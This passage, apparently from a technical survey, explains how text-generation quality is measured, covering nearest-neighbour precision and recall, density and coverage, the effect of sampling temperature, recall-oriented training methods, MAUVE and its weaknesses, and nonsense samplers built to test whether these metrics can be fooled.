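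Precision and recall depend on the number of texts, the number of neighbours and the choice of human sample. In a test with one chat model, both scores levelled off at around 3,000 texts. Using more neighbours enlarges the balls and pushes both scores towards 1, so scores computed with different numbers of neighbours are not comparable. Precision varied with a standard deviation of 0.024 across human samples but only 0.005 across generated samples, so every generator should be scored against the same human texts.

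Replacing GPT-2 Large with the larger GPT-2 XL hardly changed the biographies' scores in one experiment. With RoBERTa, a different kind of encoder, the correlation with the original scores was 0.85 for precision and 0.67 for recall. Le Bronnec and colleagues compared their scores with ratings by GPT-3.5 but not by people.

### Outliers and other weaknesses

A single unusual text can distort the estimated support. For example, if the vectors lie on a line, with human texts at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and each ball reaches the second-nearest neighbour, then the ball around 10 has radius 8 and covers everything from 2 to 18. A generated text at 16 then counts as precise, although the closest human text is 6 units away.

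Outliers in a generator's output can also inflate recall. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) note in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that models often produce varied but unrealistic samples. The balls around these samples are large and can contain human examples that the generator could not have produced, so a generator can raise its recall by scattering bad output widely.

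Naeem and colleagues propose two replacements, density and coverage, that use only the balls around the human texts. Density counts how many of these balls contain each generated text and divides by the number of neighbours. In the example, the text at 16 lies in one ball and scores 0.5, while a text at 1.5 lies in four and scores 2. Coverage is the share of human texts whose ball contains at least one generated text, so generated outliers cannot raise it.

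Density and coverage also have known target values. If the generator matched human text perfectly, the expected density would be 1, and in large samples the expected coverage would be $1-1/2^k$ for $k$ neighbours, or about 0.94 for $k=4$. Precision and recall have no such formula because their values for two identical distributions depend on the data. An evaluator can find their targets by scoring a second sample of human texts as if a generator had written it. However, *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable as the number of samples grows.

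Neither pair of scores fully solves the problem with the wide generator. If 1% of a sample of 4,000 human texts is nonsense, the sample contains about 40 nonsense texts. The balls around them may make generated nonsense count as precise, even if the generator writes ten times as much nonsense as people do.

### Why a higher temperature often fails to raise recall

A higher temperature often fails to raise recall because it also makes unacceptable tokens more likely. Verine and colleagues show that this matters most when unacceptable tokens far outnumber acceptable ones, as they do at most positions in a text.

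They analyse an artificial generator that matches human text at all but two positions. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 tokens are acceptable at each position and that people use all 50 equally often. At the first faulty position, the generator gives 90% of the probability to half of the acceptable tokens and 10% to the other half. At the second, it spreads 1% of the probability over the 49,950 unacceptable tokens. Their formulas then give:

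| Temperature | Precision, at high weights | Recall, at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

As temperature rises, recall increases at first because the neglected half of the acceptable tokens becomes more likely. It then falls because the combined probability of the unacceptable tokens at the second position grows from 1% at temperature 1 to 32% at 1.5 and 76% at 2. Real texts have many such positions. With 30 of them, the share of texts free of unacceptable tokens would fall from 74% at temperature 1 to 14% at 1.2.

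A theorem covers the general case. Let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary, $n$ the length of the text, $|S|$ the number of texts that people could write, and $G$ the largest difference between the raw scores that the model gives to any two tokens at the same position. Then, at every temperature $T$ and weight $w$,

$$\alpha(w)\le\frac{|S|}{V^n}\,e^{nG/T},\qquad \beta(w)\le\frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{|S|}{V^n}\,e^{nG/T}$$

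A token's probability is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all $V$ tokens. Each term in that sum is at least $e^{-G/T}$ times the largest, so no token can have a probability above $e^{G/T}/V$, and no text of $n$ tokens can have a probability above $(e^{G/T}/V)^n$. Precision cannot exceed the total probability of the acceptable texts, which is at most the number of those texts times $(e^{G/T}/V)^n$. As the temperature rises, $e^{G/T}$ approaches 1, and the limit on precision approaches the acceptable share of all possible texts, which is tiny.

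This limit is of little use at ordinary temperatures. If 50 of 50,000 tokens are acceptable at each position and $G$ is 20, the limit on precision drops below 1 only at temperatures above 2.9. At temperature 5 it is about $10^{-38}$ for a text of 30 tokens. The theorem therefore proves that precision and recall must collapse at high enough temperatures, but the artificial generator better explains what happens between temperatures 1 and 2.

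Both arguments assume that few tokens are acceptable. To check this, Verine and colleagues took the least predictable position in each text and counted how many tokens it takes to cover a given share of a strong model's probability. Covering 90% took 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 3.9% for stories. Covering 99% took 8% and 25%. The assumption is therefore much safer for code than for stories, and it depends on the cutoff between rare and unacceptable tokens.

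### Tests on arithmetic, code and stories

The arithmetic test resembles the artificial generator. A small model learned to write two two-digit numbers and the remainder when their product is divided by 97. Any two such numbers are allowed, but each pair has only one correct result. The training data contained too few examples with certain first digits, so the model generated those digits too rarely. Because every correct equation is known, the researchers could measure precision and recall without an encoder. As temperature increased, recall rose at first, then fell to zero.

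For code, Verine and colleagues used pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes the tests. An evaluator draws $n$ programs for a problem, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that all $k$ programs picked from the $n$ are wrong. If 2 of 10 programs are correct, pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 78%. The researchers used pass@1 as precision and the difference between pass@100 and pass@1 as recall.

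In one experiment on 165 competitive programming problems, the temperature of Llama 3.1 models ranged from 0.2 to 2. Raising the temperature gave little or no improvement in the experiment's version of recall before recall fell. Lowering it improved precision for every model except one that had been trained on feedback from running its code.

This version of recall is a weak measure of coverage. A generator that solved every problem on the first attempt would score zero because it would have no room to improve. One that wrote the same correct program 5% of the time, and wrong programs otherwise, would score 94% because 100 attempts would almost always include the correct one.

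The story test used the nearest-neighbour method with 2,000 texts. Recall again improved little or not at all as the temperature rose, and then fell. Top-p sampling with $p=0.8$ raised precision from 84.8% to 88.6% but lowered recall from 8.6% to 3.3%, and with $p=0.9$ it lowered both. The paper gives precision scores of both 84.8% and 81.4% for pure sampling from what appears to be the same model, so small differences in these scores mean little.

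### Training for recall

Since temperature can lower recall more easily than raise it, Verine and colleagues propose training models for high recall and then lowering the temperature when a task needs precision. Ordinary training weights the log-probability of every token equally, and their three methods change these weights.

The simplest method, c-Div, multiplies each token's term by $Q^{1-c}$, where $Q$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token. Ordinary training corresponds to $c=1$, and an earlier method, GOLD, corresponds to $c=0.5$. GOLD gives a token with a probability of 0.01 a weight of 0.1, so training focuses mostly on tokens that the model already predicts well. With $c=1.4$, the same token has a weight of 6.3, so training puts more emphasis on text that the model predicts poorly. TruncR drops the texts to which the model already gives the highest probability,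 and λ-PR drops single tokens whose probability is above a threshold.

In the arithmetic test, the trade-off between precision and recall improved as $c$ increased. When the researchers varied the temperature, the curves for models with higher $c$ dominated those for models with lower $c$. The story results were less consistent:

| Story model | Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B | Ordinary | 81.4% | 8.9% |
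| Olmo-1B | GOLD | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Olmo-1B | TruncR | 85.5% | 9.3% |
| Olmo-1B | c-Div | 54.2% | 11.9% |
| Olmo-1B | λ-PR | 81.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 77.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | λ-PR | 59.9% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | λ-PR | 57.1% | 26.9% |

For Olmo-1B, a small open model, λ-PR raised recall by 3.7 points with almost no loss of precision. For the two larger models, it raised recall much more, but precision fell by 17.5 and 26.2 points. Part of these larger gains may not be real, because the additional bad text can produce outliers that inflate recall. Coverage would be a useful check because generated outliers cannot inflate it.

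On simple Python problems, the recall scores are misleading. Adding precision and recall gives back pass@100, which shows how often Olmo-1B found at least one correct program in 100 attempts:

| Training of Olmo-1B | Precision (pass@1) | Recall | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.0% | 36.6% | 78.6% |
| TruncR | 29.8% | 43.3% | 73.1% |
| c-Div | 30.1% | 46.1% | 76.2% |
| λ-PR | 6.4% | 48.1% | 54.5% |

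All three methods raised recall, but only because pass@1 fell by more than pass@100 did. A programmer who could test 100 attempts would still do best with the ordinary model. Results were better for Llama 3.1 8B, where pass@100 rose from 47.8% to 51.6% with c-Div and to 50.4% with λ-PR, while pass@1 fell by about half a percentage point.

A comparison at matched precision is fairer to the new methods. Ordinary Olmo-1B reached its highest recall, 47%, at temperature 1.6, where its precision was 20%. The c-Div version had a recall of 50% and a precision of 21% at temperature 1, so it was slightly better for a user who wanted that much variety. But the new methods could be less stable in training than the ordinary one, each has at least one extra setting to tune, and the researchers could not run TruncR on the larger models because the code it builds on did not work across several processors.

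## Computing and interpreting MAUVE

MAUVE compares a generator's text with human text and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions match. Like precision-recall curves, it accounts for both the bad text a generator produces and the human text it fails to produce, but it measures them with KL divergences. Pillutla and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and other researchers have since used it to compare models and choose decoding settings.

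### Using mixtures to avoid infinite divergences

KL divergence in either direction is infinite if the first distribution can produce a text that the second cannot, so it is of little use for ranking truncated generators.

The solution is to compare each distribution with a mixture of the two:

$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

The mixture gives some probability to every text that either people or the generator could write. Because $R_\lambda(x)$ is at least $\lambda P(x)$, the ratio $P(x)/R_\lambda(x)$ is at most $1/\lambda$. The same reasoning works for $Q$, so

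$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)\le\ln\frac{1}{\lambda},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)\le\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

In an equal mixture, neither divergence can exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

Djolonga and colleagues introduced the curve that these pairs of divergences trace, the divergence frontier, in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (2019):

$$\mathcal{F}(P,Q)=\big\{\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda),\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)\big):0<\lambda<1\big\}$$

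The frontier uses mixtures because no other distribution is closer to both $P$ and $Q$. For any distribution $S$,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|S)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|S)=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)+\mathrm{KL}(R_\lambda\|S)$$

The last term is zero only if $S=R_\lambda$, so any other $S$ makes the weighted sum larger. The same construction with a different family of divergences gives the precision-recall curve as a limiting case, as *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) proves for general distributions.

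### From the frontier to a score

MAUVE converts each divergence into a number between 0 and 1, so that higher is better:

$$x(\lambda)=e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\qquad y(\lambda)=e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}$$

The scaling constant $c$ is normally 5. The corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ complete the curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

For the wide generator from the five-output example, the equal mixture gives A, B, C, D and X probabilities of 0.35, 0.275, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.055. The divergence from the generator to the mixture is then

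$$0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.35}+0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.275}+0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.20}+0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.12}+0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.055}=0.023$$

The divergence from human text to the mixture is 0.037. Multiplying by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.89, 0.83).

| Generator | Point for the equal mixture | MAUVE | Frontier integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | (0.89, 0.83) | 0.95 | 0.04 |
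| Wide, with top-k removing X | (0.94, 0.95) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Narrow | (0.33, 0.51) | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Unlike the KL divergence from reference to generator, MAUVE improves when top-k sampling removes X.

The point for the equal mixture can mislead a reader about which fault a generator has. The wide generator's main fault is nonsense, yet its first coordinate, which depends on the generator's own texts, is the better of its two coordinates. The ends of the curve are easier to interpret. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the mixture becomes human text, and $x$ approaches 0.42 for the wide generator and 0.05 for the narrow one. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, $y$ approaches 0.60 for the wide generator and zero for the narrow one. Each generator's lower value correctly indicates its larger fault, which is nonsense for the wide generator and omission for the narrow one.

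With $c=5$, the lowest possible MAUVE score is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is the area under the curve $x=(1-\lambda)^5$, $y=\lambda^5$, which results when people and the generator never write the same text. A score of 0.01 therefore means almost no measured overlap.

The choice of $c$ strongly affects the score. With $c=1$, the narrow generator's point would be (0.80, 0.87), which looks much better. Pillutla and colleagues say that changing $c$ never changes the ranking of generators, but this is certain only if one generator's curve is above the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, the ranking can change because $c$ affects how much each part of a curve adds to the area.

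The frontier integral in the last column needs no such constant. Liu and several of the same colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, compare it with the area. It averages the divergences over all mixtures:

$$\mathrm{FI}=2\int_0^1\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)\big]d\lambda=1-\sum_x\frac{P(x)\,Q(x)}{P(x)-Q(x)}\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

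A text $x$ with equal probability under both distributions adds $P(x)$ to the last sum. The integral is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the 2022 experiments, it ranked the generators in the same order as MAUVE.

### Computing MAUVE from samples

The five-output calculation uses known probabilities, which nobody has for real human text, so Pillutla and colleagues estimate the curve from samples:

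1. Collect 5,000 human texts and 5,000 generated texts. In the main experiment, GPT-2 models continued the first 35 tokens of web pages, and the human texts were the real continuations. Texts could be up to 1,024 tokens long.
2. Turn each text into a vector with an encoder, by default GPT-2 Large.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis on the combined set, keeping 90% of the variance, and scale every vector to length 1.
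4. Group all the vectors into 500 clusters with k-means, a method that places cluster centres so that vectors are close to their nearest centre. Repeat this five times and keep the best result.
5. Count the share of human texts and the share of generated texts in each cluster. These two lists of 500 shares replace $P$ and $Q$.
6. Compute $x$ and $y$ for evenly spaced values of $\lambda$, and estimate the area under the curve.

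Once the vectors exist, the calculation takes one to three minutes on a single processor core.

Many of the clusters are meaningful. In a test on news articles, 21 clusters contained at least 20 texts each, and seven of these came from only one or two websites. Others consisted mostly of Canadian newspapers, British news sites or financial sites, although the method had no information about where the articles came from. MAUVE therefore compares how often people and the generator write each broad kind of text, and differences between texts in the same cluster do not affect it.

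### Model size, decoding and length

Pillutla and colleagues first checked whether MAUVE follows known differences in quality. These are the scores for web text, where the top-p column uses the best of four values of $p$ according to MAUVE:

| GPT-2 model | Most probable token at each step | Pure sampling | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.008 | 0.589 | 0.878 |
| Medium | 0.012 | 0.373 | 0.915 |
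| Large | 0.012 | 0.845 | 0.936 |
| XL | 0.016 | 0.882 | 0.940 |

Always choosing the most probable token gives MAUVE scores close to the minimum. Top-p sampling scores highest for every model. Larger models generally score higher, except that the small model beats the medium one under pure sampling, where human raters also preferred the small model. The standard deviation across random seeds was at most 0.018, so most of these differences, though not the gap between the Large and XL models under top-p, are well beyond chance.

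MAUVE also fell steadily as the texts got longer, which fits earlier findings that models drift off topic in long texts. Generative perplexity was inconsistent for two of the four models. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of the two sets of vectors, suggested that quality improved with length.

The results for news were less clear. With the large version of Grover, a model built to write news, pure sampling had a higher MAUVE score than top-p, 0.794 to 0.750. But a classifier trained to recognise generated articles was slightly less accurate on the top-p articles, at 98.5% compared with 99.5%.

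### Agreement with human judgments

For the human study, Pillutla and colleagues compared human text and the output of eight generators (four GPT-2 models, each with pure and top-p sampling). Crowdworkers saw a prompt and two continuations of 200 to 256 tokens. They chose which was more interesting, which made more sense, and which was more likely to be by a person. The study collected 90 ratings for each of the 36 possible pairs of sources, from 214 workers in total.

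A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into one score per generator. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts how often one generator beats the other. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between these scores and each automatic measure across the eight generators. For generative perplexity and Self-BLEU, they used the distance from the human value, so that unusually low perplexity counted as a fault.

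| Measure | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.524 |

With only eight generators, small changes in rank change these correlations a lot. MAUVE's ranking differs from the human-likeness ranking only by two swaps of neighbouring generators. In both, MAUVE ranks a smaller model with top-p sampling above a larger one with pure sampling. Generative perplexity has one larger error, which accounts for more than half of its total squared rank error. It ranks the XL model with pure sampling sixth, while people ranked it third.

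The advantage also shrinks under a stricter test. Pillutla and colleagues report the lowest correlation with human-likeness that can result from moving each automatic score up or down by one standard deviation. The lowest correlation was 0.857 for a slightly revised version of MAUVE, 0.810 for generative perplexity and 0.500 for Self-BLEU.

The study cannot show whether MAUVE measures diversity well, because the workers judged only two texts at a time. Large differences in MAUVE may also correspond to small differences in human judgments. The Bradley-Terry scores imply that people would pick the human text as human-written in 58% of comparisons with the best generator (MAUVE 0.940) and in 69% of comparisons with the generator they ranked last (MAUVE 0.373).

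### Sampling error

The number of clusters and the number of texts both affect the estimate. Putting different texts in one cluster can only lower the divergences, which raises MAUVE. With fewer than about 100 clusters, every generator in the 2021 tests scored close to 1. If there are too many clusters for the number of texts, the shares of human and generated texts in each cluster differ by chance, which lowers MAUVE. With more than about 2,000 clusters, every score was close to zero. The rankings, unlike the scores, hardly changed between 100 and 5,000 clusters.

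Because of this random variation, even a perfect generator would score below 1. If both samples have $n$ texts from the same distribution over $k$ clusters, each divergence for the equal mixture averages about $k/4n$. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, that is 0.025 nats, which gives an area under the full curve of roughly 0.97. Sampling error could therefore explain about half of the gap between 1 and the XL model's 0.94.

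Pillutla and colleagues prove a bound on the average error of the frontier integral, where $C$ is an unspecified constant:

$$\text{error}\le C\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}+\frac{k}{n}\right)\ln n+\frac{1}{k}\right]$$

The first part is sampling error, which grows with the number of clusters, and the last term is clustering error, which shrinks as that number grows. The two are best balanced when $k$ grows in proportion to the cube root of $n$. The cube root of 5,000 is only about 17, but because the constants are unknown, this does not prove that 500 clusters are too many. A more detailed version of the bound is lower when a few clusters contain most of the texts, and the researchers use it to justify large values of $k$.

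The $1/k$ term also depends on an ideal clustering that groups texts by the ratio of $P(x)$ to $Q(x)$. K-means groups them by the similarity of their vectors, so the guarantee may not apply to MAUVE in practice.

Some clusters contain texts from only one of the two samples, although the other distribution may also produce such texts, but rarely. The revised MAUVE from 2022 reduces this problem by adding 0.5 to every count. This raised the score of the medium model with pure sampling from 0.373 to 0.446 and that of the XL model with top-p from 0.940 to 0.955. The ranking stayed the same, but scores from the two versions are not comparable.

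### Estimating the curve without clusters

Every point on the frontier depends only on the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$, so an evaluator can also estimate this ratio without clusters. Pillutla and colleagues tested several ways to do so:

- The nearest-neighbour method looks at the texts closest to a given text and compares how many are human and how many are generated.
- Kernel density estimation uses all the texts but gives more weight to those nearby.
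- The classifier method trains a simple model to tell human vectors from generated ones and converts its predicted odds into a ratio.
- The Gaussian method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each set of vectors.

With well-chosen settings, all four methods had rank correlations of at least 0.95 with the clustering method. But the nearest-neighbour and classifier methods could not distinguish top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95, and the classifier method also did not detect the small model's advantage over the medium one under pure sampling. The nearest-neighbour, kernel and Gaussian methods required reducing the vectors to far fewer dimensions. The researchers recommend clustering as the default because it is fast and less sensitive to its settings. They also used a different scaling constant for most of the methods, from 1 to 10, so scores are not comparable across methods.

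A more direct approach did much worse. It used the generator's own text probabilities, with GPT-2 XL's probabilities in place of the unknown human ones. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.371 with the human ratings under the stricter test.

### Why a poor estimate of the divergence can be useful

In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that MAUVE works for a different reason than its inventors gave. They show that the divergence between clusters is a poor estimate of the divergence between full distributions of text. Older divergences computed on the same clusters could work just as well or better, so the new frontier was not essential. MAUVE agreed much less with human ratings when they estimated it from five-token sequences instead of clusters. They conclude that clusters help by preserving grammar and coherence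 while ignoring surface details.

Pillutla and colleagues reply that clustering cannot be the main reason, because methods that use nearest neighbours or classifiers instead work almost as well. They attribute MAUVE's success to the embeddings. Even GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, worked well. Comparisons based on short strings failed, as did using model probabilities directly.

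Both explanations imply that MAUVE is useful because it ignores much of the difference between two distributions of text. A high score is therefore evidence that a generator's text matches human text in the features the encoder captures, but not that the full KL divergences are small.

### Errors that the encoder misses

An encoder can also fail to capture differences that matter to readers. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He et al., 2023) tested metrics by adding errors to texts and checking whether the scores fell. MAUVE with GPT-2 as the encoder was insensitive to errors at the beginning or in the middle of a text, probably because the vector comes from the model's state at the last token, which depends most on recent words.

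In the five-output example, if the encoder puts the nonsense text X in the same cluster as A, 40% of the wide generator's text falls in that cluster, compared with 41% of human text. The generator's point for the equal mixture then rises from (0.89, 0.83) to (0.98, 0.97), although a tenth of its output is still nonsense.

Limiting the length of the encoder's input can hide errors completely. Franca and Tong compared texts of up to 1,024 tokens but gave the encoder only 512 tokens of each. If the software keeps the beginning of each text, as is usual, a generator could write gibberish after the 512th token without lowering its MAUVE score.

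### One score for opposite faults

MAUVE is symmetric, so swapping the human and generated texts does not change the score. In the news test by Le Bronnec and colleagues, it therefore could not distinguish a generator that left out sport from one that added business and science.

Suppose the reference is half world news and half sport, and each topic forms one cluster. One generator writes only world news, so it covers half of the reference. Another divides its output equally among four topics, including the two in the reference, so half of its output falls outside the reference. Both get a MAUVE of 0.28. Their curves are mirror images, and their points at the equal mixture are (0.24, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.24). Publishing the curve therefore preserves the difference between the generators, but precision and recall are easier to read.

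### Sample count and choice of encoder

Franca and Tong measured how the number of texts affects MAUVE for 12 trained generators on OpenWebText. All of them scored higher with 128 texts per side than with 1,024, and the gap between the best and worst was 0.36 instead of 0.62. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81. Duo ranked fourth with 128 texts but eighth with 1,024. The rankings hardly changed on shorter news sentences.

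Pillutla and colleagues had found the same inflation when they used one cluster for every ten texts. At that ratio, 128 texts give only about 13 clusters, so each combines very different kinds of text. If an evaluator kept 500 clusters but used fewer texts, random differences between the shares would instead lower the score.

Franca and Tong also tested whether the choice of encoder matters more than the method used to compare its vectors. They combined five encoders with four comparison methods, including MAUVE and the Fréchet distance. With the same encoder, the four methods ranked 16 generators almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.97. However, four of the generators were deliberately bad samplers, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Changing the encoder had a larger effect and could move ELF-M from second place to ninth.

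This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that GPT-2 Large and RoBERTa give almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.993. However, that test included generators of very different quality, all from the GPT-2 family. Many of the generators in the newer test were closer in quality, so smaller changes could reorder them. Even in 2021, the scores themselves differed considerably, with the small model under pure sampling getting a MAUVE of 0.589 with GPT-2 Large and 0.174 with RoBERTa.

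### What to report with a MAUVE score

Published MAUVE scores for the same model can differ by a factor of 80. For MDLM on OpenWebText, *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* reports about 0.01 with 5,000 texts per side, while Franca and Tong report 0.827 with 1,024 texts per side. Franca and Tong used 1,024 sampling steps and *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* used up to 768, but the lower score hardly changed between 96 and 768 steps. The cause of the gap is unknown, and a reader who saw only one of the scores could not tell how heavily it depended on the setup.

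To make a score comparable, an evaluator needs to report:

- the reference corpus, any prompts, and the number of human and generated texts
- the length of the texts and how many tokens the encoder received
- the encoder and how it produced one vector per text
- the dimension reduction, the number of clusters and any smoothing of the counts
- the scaling constant and the software version
- the average and spread over several random seeds

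Franca and Tong provide most of this information. They used version 0.4.0 of the standard software with GPT-2 Large, a scaling constant of 5, and five random selections of texts. Their published settings do not include the number of clusters.

As with precision and recall, the evaluator should also use the same settings to score a second sample of human texts, which gives a realistic target.

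## Testing the measures with deliberately bad text

An evaluator can test any of these measures by scoring obviously bad text and checking that it comes last. Franca and Tong ran the most thorough such test in the October 2026 version of their paper. They wrote four simple programs that produce nonsense from counts of common tokens and phrases, then compared the results with those of trained models.

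### Four samplers that need no training

None of the four programs uses a neural network or consults the scorer:

- Top-k draws every token independently from the $k$ most common tokens in the corpus, in proportion to their frequency. Unlike top-k decoding, it ignores the text so far.
- Mirror-k draws the first half of a text in the same way, then copies it to make the second half.
- Periodic-k lists the $k$ most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough. Every text is identical.
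- Phrase bank-m joins five-token phrases drawn at random from the $m$ most common ones.

Three of the four-letter generators used earlier to compare diversity measures are miniature versions of these programs. Free corresponds to Top-k, Echo to Mirror and Fixed to Periodic. These are the results for texts of 1,024 tokens on OpenWebText:

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
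|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| 12 trained models (range) | 19.3 to 110.5 | 5.18 to 5.64 | 0.037 to 0.545 | 0.307 to 0.925 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 repeats a fixed list of 400 tokens, which begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". Only one trained model has a lower perplexity, and none has a higher unigram entropy. The perplexity is probably low because GPT-2 Large predicts repeated text easily, and about 60% of each text is repetition of the list. Self-BLEU and position-wise entropy both easily detect Periodic, because all its texts are the same.

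The result holds for a range of $k$. When Franca and Tong varied the length of the list, they found Periodic samplers with unigram entropies from 5.18 to 5.64, the same range as the trained models. Their perplexities were between 4.73 and 7.14, far lower than those of any trained model or human text. On the usual plot of perplexity against unigram entropy, these word lists would therefore appear to be the best generators.

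Mirror is harder to detect. Its unigram entropy is within the trained models' range, its Self-BLEU is close to that of human text, and copying the first half does not change its position-wise entropy. None of these measures compares the two halves of a text. Counting long phrases that recur within each text would reveal the copying, and MAUVE also gives Mirror a very low score.

The other two samplers are less convincing attacks on the usual pair of scores. Top-64 has better perplexity than only two of the trained models, and its unigram entropy is far too low. Phrase bank also has lower unigram entropy than any trained model, so both samplers would have been detectable from unigram entropy on this corpus.

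Franca and Tong repeated the test with 128-token texts on LM1B, a collection of news sentences. Periodic-64 had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained model. Its unigram entropy of 4.16 was again within the trained models' range.

### Adjusting perplexity for position-wise entropy

One possible repair is to divide generative perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy. This is equivalent to subtracting position-wise entropy from the logarithm of perplexity, and as noted earlier, that difference can give better scores to texts with internal copying.

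The adjustment removes Periodic's advantage. Periodic has zero position-wise entropy, so its score stays the same while the scores of more varied generators fall. But Mirror then scores better than every trained diffusion model in the comparison.

The four-letter generators show why. Free and Echo both have a position-wise entropy of 1.39 nats, so the adjustment divides both perplexities by 4. Generative perplexity cannot be lower than the exponential of joint entropy per token, which is 4 for Free but only 2 for Echo. The lowest possible adjusted score is therefore 1 for Free and 0.5 for Echo, even though Echo is more repetitive.

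Franca and Tong still suggest the adjustment for benchmarks that have to report generative perplexity. That is reasonable only alongside a check for repetition within texts.

### Less obvious failures

Jiang and colleagues prove that generative perplexity and unigram entropy together cannot rule out collapse. For any generator whose texts all have the same length, some mixture of at most three of its texts has exactly the same two scores.

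A mixture of two or three fixed texts can match a generator's scores on both measures. Each text is a point on a plot, with its average surprise under the scorer on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. The generator's position is a weighted average of these points. Any such average lies inside a triangle with three of the points as corners, or on a line between two of them, so mixing those texts in the right proportions gives the same average. Collecting more samples does not distinguish the generator from the mixture, since it only measures the same two averages more precisely.

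The researchers also built bad collections out of real web pages, which are harder to detect than lists of common words. Each collection has 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 14.91 | 5.44 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 5.74 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.24 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
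| Different texts, each repeating its first half | 4.62 | 5.26 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated passages joined together | 11.42 | 5.58 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Mixture of repetitive and joined texts | 11.37 | 5.44 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

All five bad collections have better perplexity than human text. The mixture also has almost exactly the same unigram entropy as human text, because the repetitive texts lower the average and the joined texts raise it.

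KTD, or Kernel Text Discrepancy, is the measure that Jiang and colleagues propose. It represents each text by GPT-2 Large's internal states, both across all its tokens and at the last one. If $k(x,y)$ is the similarity of two texts on a scale from 0 to 1, KTD estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(\text{human},\text{human})+\mathbb{E}\,k(\text{generated},\text{generated})-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(\text{human},\text{generated})$$

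where each term is the average similarity of two different texts. The result is about zero when generated texts resemble human texts as much as human texts resemble one another.

KTD detects occasional failures poorly. If a generator writes like people except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its texts, its KTD is $\varepsilon^2$ times the score those bad texts would get alone. With 10% bad texts, it is 1% of that score. KTD also ranks at least one of the deliberately bad collections above some trained models. In a separate comparison by the same researchers, Duo scored 0.056 and MDLM 0.073, both worse than the joined passages.

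MAUVE had different weaknesses in a test on shorter texts, with 512 texts of 128 tokens in each collection:

| Change to human text | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 0.960 |
| Four blocks of 32 tokens put in the wrong order | 49.6 | 0.954 |
| 13 tokens in the middle replaced from another text | 44.2 | 0.958 |
| Every space doubled | 14.3 | 0.073 |

MAUVE hardly changed when the text stopped making sense, but dropped almost to its minimum when only the spacing changed. Perplexity detected both kinds of damage to the meaning. An evaluator who replaced perplexity with MAUVE would therefore lose some useful information.

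### Measuring divergence by compression

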